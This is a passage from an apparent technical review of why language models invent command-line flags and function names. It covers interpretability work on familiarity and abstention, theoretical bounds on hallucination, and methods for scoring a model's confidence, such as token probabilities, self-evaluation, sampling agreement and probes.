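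For Batson, none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan example were active, and the "can't answer" features produced the apology. For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the features for unknown names and for abstention. When the researchers heavily suppressed these "known answer" and "known entity" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to name a paper.

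The error closely resembles `tar --exclude-dir`. Haiku recognized Karpathy, as it would presumably recognize tar. The paper is real but was written by other people, just as the flag is real but belongs to grep. Both wrong answers also fit the request, since the paper is about deep learning and the flag skips directories.

The experiment doesn't show whether Haiku had stored the title of any paper that Karpathy actually wrote. Suppressing the familiarity features made Haiku apologize rather than give a correct title. The error could therefore have come from missing knowledge or failed recall, and the same uncertainty would apply to an invented command-line flag.

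Lindsey and colleagues caution that the familiarity signal may reflect a deeper awareness of what the model knows, or may be only a plausible guess, based on the names in the question, about what it is likely to know. They regard the Karpathy error as some evidence of guessing. A signal based only on names would encourage an answer to any question about tar, whether about `--exclude` or an option that hardly anyone uses. To prevent invented flags, the signal would need to reflect the particular option as well as the program. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now two years old, and they conjecture that more advanced models may have better mechanisms.

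### The commit-abstain margin

Attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used a simpler measure that they could apply to thousands of questions. Just before a model writes the first token of its reply, they divide the vocabulary into a set A of tokens that typically begin an abstention and a set C of all the others. With z_t(x) as the model's raw score for token t given the input x, the commit-abstain margin is

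Δ(x) = max z_t(x) over C − max z_t(x) over A.

A positive margin means that the model's most likely answering token has a higher raw score than its most likely abstaining token. At a temperature of 1, the margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. In one of the study's examples, a Qwen model had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, so the answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as the abstaining token.

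The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, two each from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three collections. One includes questions that have no definite answer, another pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, and the third includes questions with a necessary document removed.

The sign of the margin matched what the models then did in 97.6 per cent of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, where 0.5 is chance, so the models' internal state contained information about which questions were unanswerable. Even so, the models favoured answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11 per cent for the larger Qwen model to 41 per cent for the smaller Gemma.

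They also made the opposite mistake, as a negative margin led them to abstain on 32 per cent of the test questions that had an answer. Making models more cautious would have increased these errors.

### Late corrections

Each attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the state, so the margin is approximately a sum of their contributions. This let Nguyen and colleagues search for the components that matter most. They attached an adjustable gate to each component, trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question, and observed which gates resisted being pushed open or closed. The resulting commit-abstain circuit contained 2.0 to 11.8 per cent of a model's components, with a median of 5.2 per cent.

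The components that promote answering tended to come earlier in the network than those that promote abstaining. On unanswerable questions, contributions in favour of answering built up over roughly the first 80 per cent of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. They then turned sharply negative if the model abstained. When it answered, they kept rising until about 90 per cent of the way through the network, then fell too late to reverse the result.

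Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold reduced wrongful answers from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. Extreme amplification of the answering components nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions, but even 1,000-fold amplification of the abstaining components did not eliminate wrongful answers. The researchers take this asymmetry as evidence that the correction is inherently weak. However, scaling a component by 1,000 overwhelms everything else in the state, so it would be a poor guide to normal behaviour.

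 The results at ordinary strengths are more informative, and one of them doesn't fit a simple contest between the two groups.

Removing the abstaining components made models answer more often, as expected, but so did removing the answering components. The second removal switched 31.7 per cent of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4 per cent the other way. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the answering components carry much of the information about which questions are answerable. This is plausible, since the gates had classified components by how differently they behaved on the two kinds of question. It also means that "early commitment, late correction" describes the order of events better than it explains their causes.

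All the unanswerable questions in this study were unanswerable by design, and the researchers say they did not study wrong answers to questions that have a right one. A question about how to skip a directory in tar has a right answer, which the model may have stored. The 27 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often models invent names they only partly remember.

The timing differs too. The margin describes the choice before the first token of the reply, and a reply about tar might begin harmlessly with "You can use". Once the model has written `tar --exclude`, an apology would be a very strange continuation, so the margin at that point would almost certainly favour continuing the command, whether the next token was the correct `=` or the invented `-dir`.

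### Models that answer by default

Not every model seems to abstain by default. Kazei gave Qwen3-1.7B a set of 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the model's training data ended. The model abstained 147 times, always on questions about recent events, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. It never abstained on questions about obscure older facts, and it got about two-thirds of them wrong.

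In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found a feature that produces the opening words of an abstention, typically "As of my knowledge cutoff", but no comparable feature for wrong answers. Kazei concludes that the model answers by default and needs a special trigger to abstain, which is the reverse of how Claude 3.5 Haiku works. The missing feature is weak evidence by itself, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's states. The model also never abstained on obscure older questions, which is stronger evidence.

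Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, abstained on 97.5 per cent of the recent questions that it didn't answer correctly. Kazei groups it with Gemma and Claude and suggests that training after pretraining determines the default. Llama's place in that group is less certain, because a high abstention rate doesn't show which internal pathway produced it.

Steering Qwen towards abstention mostly changed how its replies began. When the steering vector was slightly smaller in magnitude than the model's internal state, 97 per cent of the replies that had been wrong opened with words of abstention, but only 30 per cent withheld an answer. The rest still gave one. Dasu and colleagues saw something similar in code, when models warned that a package might not exist and then used it.

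Steering the other way turned most abstentions into wrong answers and left correct answers almost unchanged. Removing the model's reluctance did not uncover hidden knowledge, at least for these questions. This is a reason to doubt that telling a model not to hedge would make it produce the right flag.

A model can have a strong internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and hardly use it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that the Polish Bielik models wrote fluent biographies of made-up athletes even though their internal states indicated almost perfectly that the names were unfamiliar. The signal was already near its maximum in a model with 1.5 billion weights, yet the 11-billion-weight model still almost never abstained. A smaller test on two Gemma 4 models found a weaker version of the signal. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which also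 studied Polish models, reports that steering could suppress abstention as easily as induce it, whereas suppressing it had been harder in Gemma 2.

If a coding model works like Qwen3-1.7B or Bielik, it has only a weak default of declining to answer, so there is little for familiarity with a program to suppress. The model would invent an option for an obscure program as readily as for tar, or more readily, because it has learned less about that program.

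### How far the argument holds

Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 support the first step of this explanation, that recognizing a subject makes a model less likely to decline to answer. The evidence from Llama 3.1 8B is weaker, and results from Qwen3-1.7B and Bielik show that the effect doesn't occur in all language models. If a model rarely declines to answer anything, familiarity isn't needed to explain why it invents details.

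There is broader support for the second step, that a model can recognize a subject without recalling a particular detail about it. Calderon and colleagues found that even the strongest models often fail to recall facts they have stored, and in the Karpathy error, the model recognized the name but answered incorrectly. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* also warns that its familiarity signal cannot detect errors about familiar subjects.

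*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines such errors in Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-weight Mistral model. One example is the false statement that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He lived there, so a model may have learned a strong connection between him and the city. Stating that Brenda Johnston, an obscure person, was born in Portland is a different kind of error, because the model has no such connection.

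The researchers separated the two kinds by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 1,406 were associated. These occurred mostly with popular subjects. For the most popular subjects, 14 per cent of answers were associated errors and 34 per cent were unassociated errors. For the least popular, the figures were 1 and 94 per cent.

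Associated errors looked much like correct answers inside the model. Information flowed from the subject to the answer in a similar way, and the final states overlapped. Some of this similarity follows from how the researchers defined the group, but separate tests on the states themselves also found it.

The researchers then trained Llama to abstain on unassociated errors while still giving its correct answers. On new questions, it abstained on 82 per cent of unassociated errors but only 28 per cent of associated ones. It abstained slightly more often, 29.5 per cent of the time, on questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it directly on associated errors raised its abstention on them only to 33 per cent.

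The invented flag `tar --exclude-dir` may be partly an associated error, because a model probably connects tar strongly with `--exclude`, as it connects Obama with Chicago. The `-dir` could come from grep's `--exclude-dir` or from the wording of the request. Blocking attention to the word `tar` while a model writes the flag would show how much each part depends on the program's name. If Cheang and colleagues' result carries over to command-line flags, abstention training would be less effective at preventing invented flags for famous tools than for obscure ones.

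The argument's last step, that a model invents the detail it is missing, follows largely from how models write token by token. But a model may also give a wrong answer when the right one is present internally. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), whose paper is also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied factual errors in eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion weights. In a substantial share of the errors, they could detect the first token of the correct answer in the middle layers, although the model ended up producing a different token.

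The researchers explain these errors with a second margin, the raw score of the correct token minus that of the highest-scoring alternative. In the earlier tar example, `=` had a probability of 0.55 and `-dir` had 0.35, so the margin for the correct token is log(0.55/0.35), or about 0.45. Common tokens tend to start with an advantage. When the researchers raised the internal support for the correct token to the level typical of successful answers, most of the models chose it in more than half of the cases they had previously got wrong. Most of the full answers were still wrong, so insufficient support for the correct first token was only part of the problem.

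A model can therefore fail to abstain and then choose the wrong name, and the familiarity argument explains only the first failure. A stronger tendency to abstain might have prevented the invented flag, but it would not have produced the correct one, `--exclude`.

Models may also fail to abstain because they are too strongly inclined to comply with requests. *H-Neurons* (2025) found that fewer than 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons could help predict hallucinations, and proposed that these neurons drive a general tendency to comply. Such a tendency would fit Dasu and colleagues' finding that many models accepted fictional packages, whose names could hardly have been familiar.

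Later tests weakened the claim about specific neurons. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), switching off such neurons in three models barely changed their hallucination rates. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that suppressing such neurons as a group affected accuracy, but did not show that they were the only neurons responsible. Neither result rules out over-compliance, which could involve many more neurons.

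### Extending it to flags and functions

Applying the argument to code requires assumptions that nobody seems to have tested, including that models have familiarity features for software. The features in Gemma worked for four quite different types of entity, so models probably have them for well-known programs such as tar. It is less clear how such features respond to a program's options. The name `--exclude-dir` consists of familiar pieces and is a real flag in grep, so a feature for unknown names might not respond to it.

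In Dasu and colleagues' tests, models usually caught misspelt package names. These names may be the software counterpart of "Michael Joordan", but the models could have caught them without any such feature, simply by recalling the correct spelling.

Familiarity is also a poor test of whether something exists. The signal in the Bielik models gave similar scores to obscure real entities and made-up ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) likewise reports that models respond to nonexistent concepts much as they do to rare real ones. Fan and colleagues, however, found that models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones. Both results could be right if some models abstain only below a familiarity threshold that lies between invented items and obscure real ones. Such a signal could make a model doubt a rare but real flag as well as an invented one.

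The results on cloud services fit the argument but can't confirm it. The models Jain and colleagues tested often failed on rare functions from Amazon and Microsoft, two very familiar names. But the prompts were unfinished code, which gave the models little chance to abstain, and the models could have failed simply because they had stored or recalled the functions poorly.

Researchers could test the familiarity argument directly with the method of Ferrando and colleagues. They would ask a model about the options of many programs and record whether it answered correctly, invented an answer or declined to answer. They would then compare famous and obscure programs whose options appear equally often in the training data. If the argument is right, the model should decline less and invent more for the famous programs, and suppressing its known-entity features should reverse the difference. The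 test would also have to include the half-known programs that the original study discarded.

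## How well a model's confidence tracks whether a name is real

If a model's confidence were high for real flags, such as tar's `--exclude`, and low for ones it invented, such as `--exclude-dir` for tar, a user could look up only the doubtful flags. Researchers can already estimate confidence by reading token probabilities, questioning the model about its answer, comparing repeated answers, or training a classifier on the model's internal state. Most tests of these methods use trivia questions or whole programs, and only a few cover individual function names.

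### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the flags scored 0.7 should be real. A score ranks well if it is usually higher for real flags than for invented ones, which AUROC measures. A score can have either property without the other. In this constructed example, a model has written six real flags and four invented ones, and three methods have scored them.

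| Method | Ratings of the six real flags | Ratings of the four invented flags | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 0.6 | all 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | all 0.99 | all 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| C | four at 0.8, two at 0.4 | one at 0.8, three at 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Method A is perfectly calibrated, since it rates every flag 0.6 and six of the ten are real, but its ratings don't help identify the four invented ones. Method B is badly calibrated, but it rates every real flag above every invented one. Method C is calibrated at both levels, since four of the five flags it rates 0.8 are real, as are two of the five it rates 0.4. Its ranking is only fair, with an AUROC of 17/24. Of the 24 possible pairs of a real flag and an invented one, the real flag has the higher rating in 12 and the same rating in 10, which count half.

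Expected calibration error is a common summary of calibration. It groups answers with similar ratings, takes the gap between each group's average rating and its share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The error is zero for A and C, and 0.37 for B with all ten flags in one group from 0.9 to 1. B is still the most useful of the three, because a cut-off at 0.97 separates the real flags from the invented ones, while no cut-off makes A useful. Anyone with enough checked examples could find the cut-off for B.

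One answer can mix real and invented names. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B listing Python packages for use with tools from ECMWF, a European weather-forecasting centre. The list included `cffi` and `iris`, which exist, and `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`, which don't exist as Python packages. A single confidence score for the whole answer would be little use here, because the user needs scores that rank the first two names above the others.

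A confidence score that separates real names from invented ones well can still produce many false alarms if invented names are rare. In Dasu and colleagues' control requests, about 3 per cent of responses used something that does not exist. A score with an AUROC of about 0.88 might catch 80 per cent of invented flags while wrongly marking 20 per cent of sound commands as suspect. If 30 of 1,000 commands contained an invented flag, that would mean 24 correct warnings and 194 false ones.

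### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Better calibration alone would not stop a model from inventing facts. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model must invent some kinds of fact at a certain minimum rate.

Their argument uses a statistical method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a model's training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once in the text. The method then estimates that about one in five new statements from the same sources would be about someone whose birthday the text doesn't include. A model that reproduces the distribution of such statements has to give about a fifth of its probability to birthdays it has never read. Birthdays follow no pattern, so it will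 get about one in 365 of these right.

The model therefore makes its errors about people who are missing from the text. It may remember all 200,000 birthdays that it saw once, and their number matters only because it shows how much is missing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". For a base model trained on N examples, their bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

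err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here err is the model's error rate, and sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by N. |E_c| is the number of plausible wrong answers to question c, and the formula uses its smallest value over all questions. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It takes the answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/min|E_c| and compares their total probability under the model with their total under the training distribution.

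For birthdays there are 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 0.0055. If N is a billion examples, the third term is 0.0050, and a singleton rate of 20 per cent gives an error rate of at least 18.9 per cent, minus δ. If N is a million, the third term rises to 0.118, and the minimum error rate falls to 7.7 per cent, minus δ.

The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each question has one correct answer besides "I don't know", and that this answer is random and independent of the answers to other questions. It also assumes that the mixture of questions is the same in training and in use. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where the training data contain mistakes or a fact can be worded in several ways.

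Pretraining tends to keep the calibration error δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would fit the training text better. But a model need not stay calibrated, and one that always replies "I don't know" has a large δ yet makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable for every language model.

The bound is also compatible with a useful confidence score. When asked for an unknown person's birthday, a calibrated model spreads its probability over 365 dates, so each has a probability of about 0.003. For a birthday it has learned, the probability may be close to 1. The model still writes false dates, but their low probability shows that they are guesses.

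In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how the rate of false statements relates to miscalibration and to the share of facts seen only once in training. They used very simple models that predict each item from the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film facts, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to 50 per cent. Miscalibration rose too, which is why the share of false statements could stay well below the share of facts seen once. Language models fine-tuned on biographies showed the same trend.

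Miao and Kearns then deliberately made some models worse calibrated by repeating a small part of the training data, sometimes only 5 per cent. This cut false statements by up to 40 per cent without reducing accuracy, because the models concentrated their probability on facts they had learned well. The reduction was clear in six of eight configurations.

However, poor calibration does not generally prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's basic assumptions, any model that produces such statements will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone cannot remove the problem if the model still produces statements outside that data.

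### How much of this applies to flags

Das and Srivastava's argument assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Birthdays fit this assumption, but flags don't, because conventions make `--help` a far better guess than `--zebra` even for an unfamiliar program.

Kalai and Vempala make a similar distinction. They find no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that follow rules, or on facts that usually appear more than once, such as academic references, which authors and indexes repeat in many places. The main options of tar and grep surely appear more than once too. If a model writes `tar --exclude-dir`, the bound does not explain the error, and failed recall or competition from grep's `--exclude-dir` is a better explanation.

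The bound applies to the arbitrary part of a name, such as whether an obscure backup program spells its preview option `--dry-run`, `--dryrun` or `--simulate`. Convention narrows the choice to a few spellings, which weakens the bound. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, the term 2/min|E_c| reduces the bound to zero or below unless every question has more than ten plausible wrong answers. A model can still get such a flag wrong, but the theorem no longer sets a minimum error rate. For package names, the term is negligible because thousands of plausible strings are unused.

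Nobody appears to have counted how many command-line flags occur only once in a training set. Copied manuals complicate such a count, since a flag may appear on twenty websites that all reproduce one page. Developers also remove duplicates before training, which would leave some of those flags with a single occurrence.

### The probability of the tokens

The confidence score that takes the least compute comes from the probabilities that the model computes while it writes. The closest study to the problem of invented names is still the 2024 work on cloud services by Jain and colleagues, who used the lowest probability among the tokens of a function's name as their score. They left out the arguments, since a model may be unsure of an argument only because several values would work.

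Across a range of code models, calls with higher confidence were more often valid, and the researchers describe the confidence score as well calibrated. They also used the score to decide when StarCoder2-3B should consult documentation, and a cut-off between 0.7 and 0.8 worked best.

The score still missed many errors. GPT-4o got 61.4 per cent of its calls to the rarest functions wrong. The researchers' combined check, which flagged calls with a low probability or a name missing from an index, flagged only 50.6 per cent of all these calls, right or wrong. Even if every flagged call was invalid, the check missed more than a sixth of the invalid calls. Some of those probably had a real name but wrong arguments, which neither part of the check examined.

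A model can assign a high probability to a continuation that is false. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) makes this point about token probabilities in general, which training optimizes for predicting text, not for judging whether a program works. If most programs in the training text that skip directories use `--exclude-dir`, a high probability for that flag may accurately reflect the text even though the flag is wrong for tar.

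For whole programs, how well a model's confidence predicts correctness varies widely. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) tested five open models with 14 to 32 billion weights on four sets of Python problems. Its simplest score averages the entropy of only the five most uncertain tokens, so hundreds of routine tokens don't dilute the few critical ones. For Qwen3-14B, the score predicted whether a program would pass its tests with an average AUROC of 0.728, which matched the best method based on repeated samples and took less than a third of the computation. But the AUROC ranged from 0.813 on one set of problems to 0.570 on another.

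In the same study, entropy gave an AUROC of 0.716 when measured on the code tokens and 0.375, worse than chance, when measured on the comment tokens. For commands, this suggests measuring uncertainty only in the flag, because uncertainty in the surrounding explanation may only reflect a choice between harmless wordings.

*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It compared five methods on two sets of programming tasks and found that scores computed from a single pass through the model correlated only weakly with correctness. Neither result transfers directly to names, because a program can fail for many reasons unrelated to them. Evidence about single tokens is somewhat more relevant. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) cites a study of code completion in which high-entropy tokens were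 much more likely to be wrong.

*Beyond "What to Retrieve"* (2026) measured uncertainty about individual functions in more recent systems. A search step proposed functions from a software project, and the uncertainty score was used to identify those that did not belong in the solution. The AUROC was 0.735 with a GPT model and 0.791 with a Gemini model, and the expected calibration errors were only 0.030 and 0.041. Because all the functions were retrieved, the test measured whether they were relevant, not whether they existed. It was also small, with 26 tasks for each model.

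### Asking the model

A user who cannot see token probabilities can ask the model how sure it is, but this seems to work worse. *Functional Entropy* (2026) cites work by Spiess and colleagues (2024) in which token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence for generated code. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* found stated confidence unreliable in small models. Gekhman and colleagues asked their three models for ratings from 0 to 1, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, and all three scales performed poorly on their factual questions.

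Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not prevent wrong answers. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A better method is to show the model a finished answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced a version called P(True), which uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. For a flag, the question might be whether `--exclude-dir` is a valid tar option. The model then only has to recognize a name instead of generating the right one.

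In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, P(True) ranked correct answers above incorrect ones better than the answer's probability did, for every model and every type of question. The methods differ, for example, on a question that asked which company makes the Volvo B58. That B58 is a bus, but BMW has an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's scores for four of the six candidate answers. The last column comes from the classifier the researchers trained on internal states.

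| Answer | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Asking whether each answer was true raised the scores of the two correct answers from almost zero to above 0.9, but the wrong answers scored just as high. A model might also wrongly give `--exclude-dir` a high score, since it is a real option of a different program. The classifier ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, but gave even the best answer less than a 50% chance of being correct. Like method B's scores in the example of ten flags, its scores on this question were reliable for ranking the answers but not as probabilities.

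A model can catch many more of its own hallucinations if it reasons before judging. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 58.2 per cent of its own hallucinations when it reasoned first and 21.9 per cent when it did not. That model is several generations old, and current ones may do much better.

For software, the best direct evidence is Spracklen and colleagues' finding that three of the four models they questioned could usually tell real package names from invented ones. An equivalent test for flags would be simple to run, but the invented flags would need to be plausible, because a model that rejects `--zebra` might still accept `--exclude-dir` for a command that doesn't have it.

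### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to give the model the same request several times and check whether the answers agree. Answers should be more consistent when the model has learned the fact than when it is guessing. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave fit this expectation well.

Simple agreement has trouble with answers that differ in form but not in substance. Suppose ten requests produce `--exclude=build` five times, `--exclude='build'` three times and `--exclude-dir=build` twice. The first two do the same thing. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, groups answers by meaning before it measures how widely they are spread:

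SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C),

where P(C) is the share of probability in group C. If the three strings count as different answers, the entropy in this example is 1.03. If the two correct forms share a group, it is 0.50, which better reflects how much the model is really in doubt.

If convention strongly favours one wrong name, the samples tend to repeat the same error. If the model had written `--exclude-dir` 95 per cent of the time, semantic entropy would fall to 0.20, and by this measure the model would seem more reliable than when it was right eight times out of ten. In the Volvo example, where "BMW" had a probability of 0.761, five samples would all be "BMW" about a quarter of the time, and "BMW" would nearly always win a vote.

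Kalai and colleagues found a stable error in a task other than factual recall. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it always answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. Errors in flags could be scattered or stable. If the name is arbitrary and the model has no information about it, its guesses should scatter like the birthdays, and repeated sampling will reveal the problem. If the wrong name follows a convention or comes from a better-known tool, the guesses should cluster. Checking whether answers agree would therefore work best on the errors that the statistical bound describes and worst on those most typical of flags.

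When Spracklen and colleagues reran requests that had produced an invented package, some of the invented names came back every time and others never did.

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, tested how well disagreement between repeated runs reveals errors in a related task. They gave three open models a set of tools, such as loan and health calculators, and checked 2,411 calls per model for the right function and arguments. When three runs disagreed, the call was almost always wrong. But disagreement caught only 79 per cent of wrong calls by gpt-oss-20b, 73 per cent by Llama-3.1-8B and 45 per cent by a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The models repeated the other wrong calls in all three runs. The prompt listed the available functions, so the models were mostly choosing wrongly rather than misremembering.

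Voting also does little to find a better answer. Gekhman and colleagues' models answered an average of 21.2 per cent of questions correctly with greedy decoding, and 22.0 per cent when the researchers took the most common of 1,000 samples. A perfect judge choosing among the same samples would have reached 44.3 per cent, because the right answer was often among them but was not the most common.

Comparing different models should work better than sampling one model repeatedly, because most invented package names appear in only one model's output. It would still miss the invented names that many models share, which Churilov found to be among the most frequent.

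### Reading the internal state

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct, from the numbers a model computes as it runs. Training one requires labelled examples. It also requires access to those numbers, so outside users usually cannot build a probe for a commercial model.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, compared probes with other methods on Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on questions from the HaluEval dataset, then measured every method's AUROC on other HaluEval questions and on 4,000 examples from another dataset, TriviaQA.

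| Method | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, adjusted for length | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| SelfCheckGPT (agreement among samples) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| HaloScope (probe) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| HalluSAE (probe) | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The probes were clearly best on questions like those in their training data, but all three did worse on the new collection, and one fell below token entropy. A probe trained on trivia could lose still more accuracy on commands. HalluSAE, which uses 100 features found by a sparse autoencoder, is the researchers' own method, so independent tests may be less favourable. Semantic entropy requires several samples but was hardly better than token entropy on TriviaQA.

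Gekhman and colleagues note that a probe that separates correct statements from incorrect ones may only be detecting uncertainty, and that a model can represent that an answer is wrong without having stored the right one. Such a probe could mark `--exclude-dir` as wrong, but the model might not have stored the correct name. To reduce this problem, they trained their classifier mostly on questions the model could answer, and tested whether it ranked the correct answer above many other answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues (2024) had earlier used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers.

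In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming problems and recorded its internal state at the last token of each prompt, before it wrote any code. A linear classifier used that state to predict whether the model's first program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881 on problems not used to train the classifier.

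Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, and prompt length alone scored 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the internal states, the classifier still reached 0.842. However, the problems ranged from easy to hard, so the classifier may mostly have detected difficulty through signals other than length. It would still help in deciding which programs to check, but it gives the whole program one score before the model has written any names. That score cannot show which function the model invented, or whether it invented any.

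Healy and colleagues' probe focuses more closely on names, combining the states at the first token of the function's name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket. They report that it detected wrong calls with a recall of 0.86 for gpt-oss-20b, 0.73 for Llama and 0.74 for Qwen. For every model the recall equals the accuracy, as would happen if the researchers had averaged recall over correct and wrong calls. The figures may therefore not be comparable with those for agreement, which had an overall accuracy of about 0.94.

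*CoHalLo* (2025) tries to locate the faulty part of a program. It uses a probe to reconstruct the program's syntax tree (the structure of its expressions and statements) from the model's internal states, then marks the places where this tree differs from the actual one. It probably would not catch many invented names, because a call like `sorted(xs, descending=True)` has a normal structure and only the parameter name is wrong.

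The commit-abstain margin is another internal score that ranks questions fairly well, but it measures whether a question is answerable, not whether a particular name exists. To build a probe for names, researchers would need thousands of flags and functions that a model had written, each labeled real or invented according to the software's documentation. They would also have to test the probe on tools absent from its training examples, because otherwise it might only detect which tools the model learned poorly.

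### What post-training and reasoning change

Pretraining rewards a model for matching probabilities, but later training usually rewards it for good answers. Suppose that, for a group of similar requests, one flag is right 60 per cent of the time and another is right the remaining 40 per cent. A model that chooses them in those proportions will be right 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always chooses the first will be right 60 per cent of the time. Training that rewards only success therefore pushes the first flag's probability towards 1, although that flag is still wrong 40 per cent of the time.

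OpenAI published the best-known example of the effect in a chart that Kalai and Vempala reproduce. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and choosing among four answers is very different from writing out a command-line flag.

More recent but less direct evidence supports the same conclusion. Yeom and colleagues found that when the right answer was also likely, large instruction-trained models gave wrong first tokens higher probabilities than base models did. A probability cut-off chosen on a base model would therefore let more errors through after instruction training.

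Training can damage a model's calibration without changing how its confidence ranks names. If training raises the model's confidence in one flag from 0.6 to 0.97 and in another from 0.9 to 0.999, their order stays the same, and a higher cut-off can still separate them. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B had both gone through post-training, so their results suggest that much of the ranking information survives it. Some may still have been lost, since neither study compared its model with the base version.

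Reasoning makes confidence harder to measure. If a model settles on `--exclude-dir` while reasoning, it will probably assign the flag a probability close to 1 when copying it into the final command. A score based on that command would then measure how reliably the model copies, while its uncertainty about the flag would lie earlier, in text that providers may not reveal. Sampling avoids this problem because each attempt includes its own reasoning. But Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made answers more consistent as well as more accurate, and any remaining errors may also be more consistent.

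Reasoning can remove some stable errors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out DEEPSEEK letter by letter and counted its single D correctly, where DeepSeek-V3 had failed ten times. A model cannot work out an arbitrary flag by spelling it, though reasoning may help it recall one. Nobody appears to have measured how reasoning or post-training changes a current model's calibration on flags or function names.

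## When a model should abstain, and how training shapes the choice

A user who knows how confident a model is about a flag still has to decide how much confidence is enough. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone trying out tar commands loses little if the model guesses wrong, but a wrong option in a nightly backup script could go unnoticed for a year.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs k points. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, giving it earns on average

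p − k(1 − p).

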